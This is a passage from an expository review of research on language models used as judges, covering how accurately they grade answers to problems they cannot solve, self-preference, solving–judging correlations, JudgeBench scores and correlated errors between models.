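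The figures are rough because strong judges fail few problems. Qwen2.5 72B's MATH500 result, for example, is based on 20 examples. The small numbers may partly explain why Roytburg and colleagues found 54% where Chen and colleagues had found 86%. The two studies also average differently, with Chen and colleagues giving equal weight to each of the seven opposing models, even one that supplied only a handful of the relevant pairs.

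Two of these judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, also appear in Krumdick and colleagues' study, so the table helps estimate how much self-preference could distort the results there. Llama's extra votes for its own wrong answers are highest on MMLU, at 23 percentage points. If a third of its pairs on unsolved questions included its own response, removing the extra votes would raise its accuracy on those questions by about 8 points. Assuming no ties, its kappa would rise from 0.39 to about 0.54, still well below the 0.79 on solved questions. For Qwen, the correction is about 3 points. Self-preference probably widens the gap between solved and unsolved questions but is unlikely to account for most of it. The estimate assumes that judges behave on finance questions roughly as they do on these benchmarks.

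Roytburg and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about what an above-chance score on unsolved problems means. When Qwen2.5 72B judged answers to MMLU questions it had failed, its votes depended on which model had written the correct answer. The probability that it voted for another model's wrong answer was 19% when GPT-4o had written the correct one, but 87% when Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had written it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the probabilities were 25% and 89%.

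These judges may have been picking the answer that seemed to come from a better model. Better models are right more often, so this strategy beats chance when the correct answer in a pair tends to come from the stronger model, but it fails when a weak model happens to be right. Some of Llama 3.2 1B's correct answers were probably lucky guesses with poor reasoning, which would make them hard to recognise as correct.

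Krumdick and colleagues note that pairs of responses can be relatively easy to judge when the two differ greatly in quality. This could be why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B kept some of their agreement with the experts in pairwise grading but lost most of it in single grading, with no second response to compare. If so, their pairwise scores on unsolved questions would not indicate how well they do on tasks such as choosing among several answers from the same model, which all look about equally good.

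### Eleven judges on 21 tasks

Lin and colleagues compared solving and judging on a wider range of tasks and concluded that the two abilities are largely independent. This seems to contradict the drop in the finance study.

Three models, Ministral 8B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, wrote the candidate answers. Eleven mostly stronger models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families judged these answers one at a time. Fourteen of the 21 tasks are subjects from MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and three are sets of arithmetic word problems. Each task had 100 questions with three candidate answers per question, so every judge gave 300 verdicts per task. Each judge also tried once to solve each question.

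The other four tasks are based on conversations with chatbots. The question is which of two replies people preferred, and a judge solves it by picking the same reply. The judge then decides whether another model's pick was right. This measures how well a judge predicts people's preferences, so the results provide little evidence about problems with a correct answer. MMLU Pro is more relevant, and at 4,200 verdicts per judge it is also by far the largest part of the study.

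The results in the standard condition come from judges that were already prompted to solve the question step by step and then compare their answer with the candidate's before giving a verdict.

On MMLU Pro, the judges' F1 scores were between 86% and 91% on questions they had solved and between 33% and 55% on those they had not. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest on unsolved questions, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, scored lowest. The mix of candidate answers probably explains this, since the three answering models rarely get a question right when a 405-billion-parameter model cannot solve it. A judge that accepted every answer would score 33% if a fifth of the answers were correct, and 55% if 38% were. The F1 scores on unsolved questions could therefore come from judges that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones or from judges that can do so fairly well.

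On a set of harder arithmetic problems, Mistral Medium 3 has an F1 of 0% for unsolved questions, but only because it solved every question in the set and left none to score.

Lin and colleagues give a more informative breakdown into four cells, by whether the judge had solved the question and whether the answer it judged was correct. On MMLU Pro and the chatbot tasks, the judges did better on correct answers than on wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on wrong answers to questions they had solved themselves, so they apparently accepted about 40% of those wrong answers.

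Much of this pattern comes from the judges' leniency, which raises their accuracy on correct answers and lowers it on wrong ones. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was actually correct.

More surprisingly, the judges accepted many correct answers to questions they had failed to solve. The prompt told the judge to solve the question and compare answers. A judge that reached the same wrong answer as before and stuck to it would have rejected nearly all of these correct answers. The judges must therefore often have reached a different answer when they could see the candidate's, or set their own aside. When the candidate's answer is wrong, the same tendency leads to a false acceptance.

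To separate the effect of solving from the effect of the candidate answer, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge solved it, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the candidate answer was correct. The correlation between G and J with the linear influence of A removed is

r(GJ·A) = (r(GJ) − r(GA) × r(JA)) / √((1 − r(GA)²)(1 − r(JA)²))

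where r(GJ), r(GA) and r(JA) are the ordinary correlations between each pair of variables. A value of 0 would mean that, for candidate answers of equal correctness, the judge is as likely to be right on questions it failed as on questions it solved.

On the three benchmarks that Lin and colleagues discuss in detail, there are 33 partial correlations, one for each of the 11 judges on each benchmark. Of these, 25 are below 0.3 and the other eight are between 0.3 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues call values below 0.3 weak and take them as evidence that judging is largely independent of solving.

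### Why a weak correlation can hide a large drop

This conclusion is doubtful because a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can be small even when one makes a big difference to the other. Suppose a judge solves 80% of problems, and its judging accuracy is 90% on those and 60% on the rest. Its error rate is four times as high on the problems it failed to solve, so few people would call its judging independent of its solving. Yet the correlation between solving a problem and judging it correctly is only 0.33.

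The general formula, leaving out the adjustment for the candidate answer, is

r = (a₁ − a₀) × √(s(1 − s)) / √(a(1 − a))

where s is the share of problems the judge solves, a₁ and a₀ are its judging accuracy on solved and unsolved problems, and a is its judging accuracy overall. In the example, a is 0.84, so r = 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.367 = 0.33. A few other cases show how little the correlation reveals about accuracy on unsolved problems:

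| Share of problems solved | Judging accuracy, solved | Judging accuracy, unsolved | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 0.27 |

In the last three rows, the judge is right only half the time on the problems it can't solve, yet the correlation stays below 0.5. In the last row it counts as weak because the judge fails to solve so few problems. A correlation near 1 would require a judge that is almost always right on the problems it solved and almost always wrong on the others. In single grading, being almost always wrong means accepting the wrong answers and rejecting the correct ones, which no one would expect of a judge that was guessing.

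Lin and colleagues' figures for MMLU Pro are consistent with a substantial drop in judging accuracy on questions the judge cannot solve. All 11 partial correlations are positive, ranging from 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Llama 3.1 405B at 0.28. If, for illustration, Llama 3.1 405B solved 70% of the questions and judged 80% of the answers correctly, a correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a judging accuracy of about 87% on solved questions and 63% on unsolved ones. These percentages are approximate because the formula ignores the adjustment for the candidate answer.

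Two things may also lower the measured correlations. First, sorting questions by a single attempt adds noise. Second, a lenient judge accepts most correct answers whether or not it has solved the question. If solving mainly helps the judge reject wrong answers, the correlations average a large effect on wrong answers with a small effect on correct ones.

However, the effect may not be concentrated there. Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) grouped problems by how hard they were for models in general. They found that judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but found no clear trend in how often judges rejected wrong answers.

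Lin and colleagues are right that solving a question is far from enough for a judge to assess answers to it well. The best evidence is their judges' record on wrong answers to questions those judges had solved. Yi's low agreement on the finance questions it had solved also supports this. But Lin and colleagues' correlations don't show that a judge is about as reliable on the questions it fails as on the ones it solves.

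### Judges that reason at length, and harder questions

Most of the judges so far are ordinary chat models. Reasoning models might do better on problems they failed to solve, because they work through a long chain of thought before answering, which gives them more chances to detect a mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested this with five models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared these reasoning models with ordinary models of the same families and sizes, which gave their verdict either immediately or after a short chain of thought. On MATH500 and MMLU, judges that gave an immediate verdict preferred their own wrong answers most often. Judges that used a short chain of thought did so less often, and the reasoning models did so least. The relative improvement was larger on mathematics and programming than on MMLU, where the answer often depends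 on whether the judge knows a fact.

The improvement may not mean that reasoning models are better at grading problems they can't solve. A judge that reasons at length while grading may solve a problem it got wrong the first time, especially when it is shown a correct answer, in which case the problem was within its ability. Repeated attempts at each problem would separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues sampled only one answer per problem.

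Roytburg and colleagues found a less consistent benefit when they asked ordinary models to reason step by step before voting. They looked only at how much more a judge preferred its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. This difference shrank for some judges, but it seemed to grow for the Qwen models and rose on MMLU overall. So reasoning before the verdict may make a judge more accurate in general without making it more neutral about its own mistakes.

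More recent evidence on very hard questions doesn't separate those the judge solved from those it failed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to be extremely difficult for AI. One model proposed an answer and another reviewed it. When a Claude Haiku model reviewed a Claude Sonnet model's answers, it accepted 25.0% of the correct answers unchanged and 32.1% of the wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that accepted answers were more likely to be right. When a Gemini model reviewed a GPT model's answers, it accepted 73.5% of the correct ones and 36.9% of the wrong ones.

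Treated as single grading, these reviews had a balanced accuracy of 46% for the Haiku reviewer and 68% for the Gemini one. Both reviewed answers to the same questions, but the answers came from different models, so part of the difference may come from how easy the mistakes were to spot. The paper suggests that a reviewer without the necessary knowledge may challenge only the claims it partly understands. That would explain how the Haiku reviewer could question many answers without catching more of the wrong ones. But without each reviewer's own solutions to the 513 questions, there is no way to tell how much of the Gemini reviewer's advantage comes from questions it could answer itself.

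In a much smaller test, Gozel did check what the judges could solve, by having two judges attempt programming tasks three times each and scoring the attempts with hidden tests. On a task about intervals, the more expensive, frontier judge succeeded only once, and its failures showed a misconception about intervals that touch. It then praised a closely related bug in a candidate program it was grading. The smaller, cheaper judge solved the task all three times and was not misled by the bug.

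Three attempts at one task are far too few to establish a rate, but the example shows why a judge's general ability, or its price, can be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular problem. Checking took twelve calls per judge and cost about 3 pence in total for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the frontier one. However, scoring those attempts required trustworthy tests, which someone who needs a judge for new problems usually doesn't have.

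## How closely judging follows solving across models

On Gozel's interval task, the cheaper of the two models solved the problem more reliably and was also the better judge. Across hundreds of problems, models that solve more also usually judge more accurately. The link is strong on average but weaker on hard problems, and a model that solves far more problems than another may judge only slightly better.

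Solving and judging accuracy can be correlated across models even if every judge guesses whenever it fails to solve a problem. Suppose all judges are right about 90% of the answers to problems they solve and 50% of the answers to the rest. A judge that solves 40% of the problems then judges 66% of the answers correctly, and one that solves 80% judges 82% correctly. The correlation between solving and judging accuracy across these judges would be 1. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that good solvers can judge problems they cannot solve. The 40-point gap between solved and unsolved problems in this example is realistic. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that two models were 34 to 46 percentage points better at finding the first wrong step in a solution when they had solved the problem themselves.

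### Four models on JudgeBench

When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench in October 2024, they expected models' judging ability to go with their solving ability. They reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, so they kept only the questions on which GPT-4o was inconsistent. They then paired one of GPT-4o's correct answers with one of its wrong ones. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge can't pick the right one by recognising the style of a stronger model.

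Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, 98 on reasoning problems and 56 on competition mathematics problems from LiveBench, and 42 on programming contest tasks from LiveCodeBench.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve these problems and compared each model's solving accuracy with its judging accuracy. The researchers prompted the judges to write their own answer before analysing the two candidates. Each cell below gives solving accuracy, then judging accuracy, both in percent.

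| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

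The original table appears to swap Llama's solving figures for reasoning and mathematics, and the version above corrects this. The original table lists 67.86% for reasoning, which matches 38 of the 56 mathematics problems but no whole number of the 98 reasoning problems.

In mathematics, all four models did better as judges than as solvers. The lead was 27 points for Gemini and 16 for GPT-4o, but Llama's lead after the correction was only one problem. In coding, all four did worse as judges, by 14 to 38 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate and that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. The order of the answers may also have lowered the coding scores, since JudgeBench marks a judge wrong if its choice changes when the answers are swapped. Gemini's 26% in coding is about what coin flips would produce under this rule.

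Gemini's result in mathematics suggests that a model can judge pairs correctly even on problems it failed to solve. Gemini solved 21 of the 56 problems and judged 36 pairs correctly, so at least 15 of those pairs came from the 35 problems it had failed. That is 43% of the failed problems, compared with 25% for coin flips, and the true share is higher if Gemini misjudged any of the problems it solved. But the result is based on one attempt per problem, and a judge with a stable but irrelevant preference would average 50%.

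Across all 350 problems, three of the four models score nearly the same as judges and as solvers. This is partly a coincidence, because guessing produces different scores in the two roles. Guessing solves about a tenth of the ten-option knowledge questions and almost none of the open-ended problems, whereas a judge can score 25% or even 50% without knowing the subject. GPT-4o's solving accuracy also depends on how the problems were selected, since Tan and colleagues removed the ones it always or never solved.

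The four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and Claude leads Gemini by 24 points in solving and 17 in judging. The correlation between overall solving and judging scores is 0.99, but with only four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1. This supports a positive link but doesn't establish its strength. The evidence is weaker still for single fields. GPT-4o was the best judge of mathematics despite solving fewer problems than Llama or Claude, but with 56 pairs the margin of error is about 12 points.

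### JudgeBench scores since then

Reasoning models soon did better on the same test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1 73.1%, while the best ordinary chat model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.3%. The most recent scores are much higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges in September 2026, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested another group in October.

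| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Subramanian |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | Subramanian |
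| Qwen3.5 4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | Subramanian |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% | Subramanian |
| Qwen3.5 4B, without reasoning | 65.6% | Subramanian |

These figures are not comparable with the 2024 ones because the scoring is more lenient. Li and colleagues show each pair in one order, and Subramanian mostly averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, so random guessing scores 50% in both tests. The lenient scoring doesn't explain the whole rise, though, because the older GPT-4.1 trails GPT-6 Astra by 21 points when both are scored the same way.

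High scores on JudgeBench are also weak evidence of how accurately a judge evaluates answers to problems it can't solve. Tan and colleagues chose the questions because GPT-4o was inconsistent on them in 2024, but the newest models probably solve most of them.

Comparing one model's scores with and without reasoning is more useful here than comparing different models, which also differ in size, training data and much else that could affect both solving and judging. GPT-5.6 scored about 9 points higher when it could reason before its verdict, and the small Qwen3.5 4B scored 18 points higher. Reasoning gives the judge a chance to solve the problem, but the judge can also use it to check the candidates' steps.

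Results from decision models suggest that judging depends heavily on solving the problem. A decision model returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text, so it can't work through a problem in writing. Li and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Jev was within about two points of Astra where the judge could find the verdict in the text, for example by comparing an answer with supplied evidence. It was 13 points behind on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

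The decision models had mostly been limited by not knowing the answer. When Subramanian then gave 14 of these models a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it judged with reasoning. The smallest model, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%.

Subramanian also found that general ability predicts judging accuracy across decision models. Models' scores on two public leaderboards of decision tasks, none of which involve judging, had correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 with their average judging accuracy on three benchmarks. Without the Kev models, whose leaderboard entries are for later versions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.89. These results support a link between judging and general ability more than one between judging and solving, because the leaderboard tasks involve choosing between options rather than solving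 problems from scratch.

### Fifteen models, by difficulty

Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) studied the link with more models and across a range of problem difficulty. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both solver and judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks. Eight cover mathematics, one (MMLU-Pro) covers college-level knowledge, and three, grouped as "natural language reasoning", cover logic, reading comprehension and graduate-level science.

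Solving accuracy was the average over 64 attempts per problem. When judging, each model was given one candidate answer at a time, without a reference answer, and wrote an explanation before its verdict. It graded answers from all 15 models, including its own. Judging was scored by balanced accuracy.

Across all problems, better solvers were clearly better judges. The relationship was nearly linear in mathematics and knowledge, and looser in natural language reasoning. Yefan Zhou and colleagues then divided the problems into ten bands by the 15 models' average solving accuracy, and examined three levels of difficulty in detail.

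| Difficulty | Average solving accuracy | Judging accuracy as the judge's solving accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levels off near 65% in mathematics and stays flat in the other two fields |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises in a line until the judge solves about 90%, then climbs steeply |

The judges scored below 50% on the hard natural language reasoning problems, which can happen when questions have only three or four options. In that field, solving accuracy explained almost none of the differences between judges.

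A judge with 65% balanced accuracy is not much use for comparing models, because a true 20-point gap between two of them would show up as 6 points in its scores.

Outside natural language reasoning, the correlations on hard and easy problems were below 0.85. Those links could still be strong, and with 15 models, the correlations alone can't show whether the difficulty levels differ. A measured correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.95, and one of 0.9 has an interval of about 0.72 to 0.97. The shapes of the curves are better evidence of a difference. On hard and easy problems, a flexible curve explained 10 to 20 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did, while on medium problems the two fitted equally well.

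### How many points a better solver gains

A correlation above 0.9 between solving and judging means that the judges lie close to a line, but judging accuracy may still rise only slightly as solving improves. In the medium mathematics band studied by Yefan Zhou and colleagues, a judge that solved about 50% of the problems had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, while Qwen3 32B, which solved about 80%, had a balanced accuracy of about 75%.

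For comparison, consider a judge that solves the problem and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. If the judge's mistakes never coincide with the candidate's, it rejects every wrong answer, and it accepts correct answers as often as it solves the problem. With a solving accuracy of p, its balanced accuracy is

(p + 1) / 2

The last column of the table below gives this figure. The other percentages are approximate values from Yefan Zhou and colleagues' mathematics results.

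| Average solving accuracy in the band | Judge | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | If it only compared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5 72B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 20–30% | Qwen3 32B | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 40–50% | Another model | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3 32B | 80% | 75% | 90% |

Qwen3 32B did not make full use of its solving ability when judging. It judged less accurately than it could have by comparing its own answers with the candidate answers, and the gap was larger where it solved more problems. The last column somewhat overstates the accuracy of comparing answers, because different models often make the same mistake. But even if 30% of the judge's wrong answers matched a wrong candidate answer, Qwen3 32B would reach 87% in the last row by this method.

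Yefan Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau on hard problems to even their best models solving these problems too rarely. They think reliable judging requires more solving ability than any of the 15 models had. This may be true, but the judges could sometimes solve these problems. Qwen3 32B solved them more than half the time and still judged no better than a model that solved them 40% of the time. The plateau therefore shows that extra solving ability helped little on these problems, but not how well a judge does on problems it never solves.

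Models that solve easy problems equally well can still differ as judges. On mathematics problems that the average model solved more than 90% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both had a solving accuracy near 100%, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 10 points. Yefan Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to skill at noticing subtle mistakes in other models' work. Solving accuracy can't measure that skill when all the models being compared solve almost every problem.

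### Whether the pattern holds for other models

Yefan Zhou and colleagues checked some of their findings with two reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and 32B in "thinking" mode. As problems got easier, these models accepted more of the correct answers, as the ordinary judges did, and rejected more of the wrong ones, which the ordinary judges did not do consistently. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, also accepted more correct answers to easier problems. The checks did not cover the link between solving and judging, and two or three extra models would be too few to settle it. It is uncertain whether reasoning judges also level off on hard problems.

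Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in two newer models, Jev and GPT-6 Astra. They measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On the items that all 13 judges got right, both models scored almost 100%. On the items that three to nine of them got wrong, Jev scored 13 to 15 points lower than GPT-6 Astra, and 29 to 42 points lower on JudgeBench alone. On the 311 items that at least ten of them got wrong, both models scored 9.6%.

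That last figure is suspiciously low, since guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues say that many labels in this group are questionable, so the two models may have been right more often than they were scored. Errors in an answer key can make all good judges look equally bad on the hardest problems, and they could also explain some of the flattening in other studies.

The bands in Yefan Zhou and colleagues' study require an answer key, which someone grading new problems doesn't have. They therefore repeated the analysis with an estimate that needs no key. A small model, Qwen2.5 3B, answers each problem eight times, and the difficulty is

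difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

where pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1 if all differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. The link between solving and judging varied with this estimate in much the same way. The estimate does fail on problems where the small model makes the same mistake every time, because it treats them as easy.

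### When the judge's own answer is in every pair

Chen and colleagues reported some of the most direct support for the claim that better solvers are better judges. In April 2025, they measured 11 judges on pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The correlation between solving and judging accuracy was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+ programming tasks. With only 11 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the MMLU correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

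Part of this correlation comes from the design. One answer in every pair was the judge's own, so a judge could get a high score just by voting for itself. Suppose it solves a share s of the problems, the opposing model solves a share g, and their successes are independent. Among the pairs with one correct answer, the judge's own answer is the correct one in a share

s(1 − g) / [s(1 − g) + g(1 − s)]

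If the opponent solved half of the problems, a judge that always voted for itself would score 80% if it solved 80% of the problems and 40% if it solved 40%. Across such judges, solving rate and judging accuracy would be perfectly correlated, even though none of them had read the answers.

Real judges don't always vote for their own answers, but the better solvers among the 11 did so more often. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues call a judge's vote for its own correct answer legitimate. But Qwen usually solved these problems when its opponents didn't, so voting for itself without comparing the answers would also have been right most of the time.

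Roytburg and colleagues reran these experiments in January 2026 to measure self-preference rather than the correlation. Their results suggest that some of the link is real. On problems each model had failed, and with no answer of its own to prefer, Qwen2.5 72B made fewer judging errors than Qwen2.5 3B on all three benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the two models failed different problems.

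Other studies without this design problem also find that better solvers are generally better judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports this for judges that grade other models' solutions as well as their own. Lin and colleagues find it on all their datasets but warn that dataset averages can't show why. *S2J* also finds it on average, but notes that models often solve problems less well when judging than when only solving.

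### Choosing a judge by its solving accuracy

Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model solves problems in a field before using it as a judge there. They also suggest keeping several judges and sending each question to the one that best solves that kind of problem. This advice is reasonable when the candidates differ widely in ability, because a model that solves twice as many of the relevant problems as another is very likely to be the better judge of them, at least on problems of medium difficulty.

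A small lead in solving is a much weaker reason to prefer a judge than a large one. Solving accuracy also doesn't show how accurate the chosen judge will be. In the mathematics results above, judges that solved 40%, 50% and 60% of the problems all had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of grading. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini. Li and colleagues had both models judge, without any reference text, whether general chatbot responses contained made-up claims. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 54%. Half of the responses were labeled as containing made-up claims, so both scores were close to chance, but the models' average stated confidence was well above 90%. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would lower both scores.

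A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. On a shared set of mathematics problems, Yefan Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. A judge that looks reliable on a weak model's answers may therefore be unreliable on a strong model's. Lu and colleagues found that a judge helps less when its solutions resemble those of the model it grades. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking those of models from other families.

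A better judge sometimes improves results too little to justify its higher price. Yefan Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B to filter mathematics answers, and measured how much the share of correct answers rose when they kept only those the judge accepted. Neither judge raised that share by more than about 10 percentage points on the easiest problems, the hardest problems, or answers from strong models. GPT-4o had a clear advantage only between these extremes.

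Public benchmark results make it easy to shortlist good solvers. Anyone with an answer key for the relevant kind of problem can then measure judging accuracy directly by collecting candidate answers and having each judge grade them. Yefan Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as judges on half of the problems, then used them as filters on the other half. On the hardest problems, the two models had similar balanced accuracy on the first half and were about equally useful as filters on the second. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o was clearly better on both halves.

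## Why judges go wrong on problems they cannot solve

A judge that cannot solve a problem still has to give a verdict. It may compare the candidate answer with its own wrong solution, or make the same mistake as the candidate. It may also go by how the answer is written, or accept the answer because it sees no error. These lead to different errors, and the judge's accuracy depends on how often each one happens.

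Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) give an example that can illustrate all four. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match only if he returns one of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The 15 models in the study solved it in 7.5% of attempts.

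### A wrong solution of the judge's own

GPT-4o was given a correct answer to the bag problem, 1/3, to judge. It agreed that Bob could draw any of six balls and that two of them would make the bags match, but then stated that the probability should be 1/5 and rejected the answer. If the candidate had answered 1/6, comparing it with 1/5 would have led GPT-4o to reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason.

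This could explain why judges accept fewer correct answers as problems get harder, while their rejection of wrong answers shows no clear trend. On harder problems, more of the judges' own solutions are wrong. A wrong solution conflicts with every correct answer, but also with most wrong answers, as long as those vary.

To measure how often this happens, Yefan Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini review GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether GPT-4o had worked out any of the solution itself and, using the answer key, whether that work contained a mistake. The share of wrongful rejections containing such a mistake grew with difficulty and was 39.1% on hard problems.

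The figure doesn't prove that the mistakes caused the rejections. A judge might decide to reject an answer first and then produce faulty work to support that decision. It would help to know how often GPT-4o made similar mistakes while accepting correct answers, but the study doesn't report this.

GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in the other 60% or so of the wrongful rejections. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, suggests another cause. On competition mathematics, the best judges in the test sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation.

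Sometimes the judge's answer is true in the real world but doesn't follow from the question's premises. In another example from Yefan Zhou and colleagues, the premises establish that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles. The reference answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5 72B found the candidate's reasoning mostly correct but rejected its answer of "uncertain" because it is common knowledge that platypuses are not reptiles.

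### The same mistake in both

If the candidate also answers 1/5, a judge that arrived at 1/5 will accept it. The mistake is easy to make because Bob has to return a ball of the colour Alice gave him, and the five colours can seem equally likely. The candidate may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

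Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. A judge from a different company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

Errors in the answer key may account for some of this agreement. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the right option are counted as sharing a mistake, and this happens most often with accurate models. Agreement is probably lower on open-ended problems, which have many more possible wrong answers.

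Kim and colleagues also simulated judges that accept an answer only if it matches their own. Suppose such a judge fails 20 of 100 questions, and when the judge and the candidate are both wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. If a weak candidate gets 15 of those 20 questions wrong, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones, so the candidate's score is 4 points too high. If a stronger candidate gets only 10 wrong, the judge accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, so the score is 4 points too low. On HELM, the simulated judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

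A judge is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than another model's. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This may be because a model has the same blind spots when judging as when answering, although a familiar style could also make it more likely to accept its own answers.

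Judges also share mistakes with each other, which limits the value of a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine judges, worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

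A judge that repeats a candidate's mistake might have made the same mistake alone or might have picked it up from the candidate, which is called anchoring. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Most of these judges' errors came from adopting the candidate's interpretation of the puzzle. To distinguish anchoring from inability, the judge must reach its own answer independently of the candidate's, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026).

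### Judging by appearance

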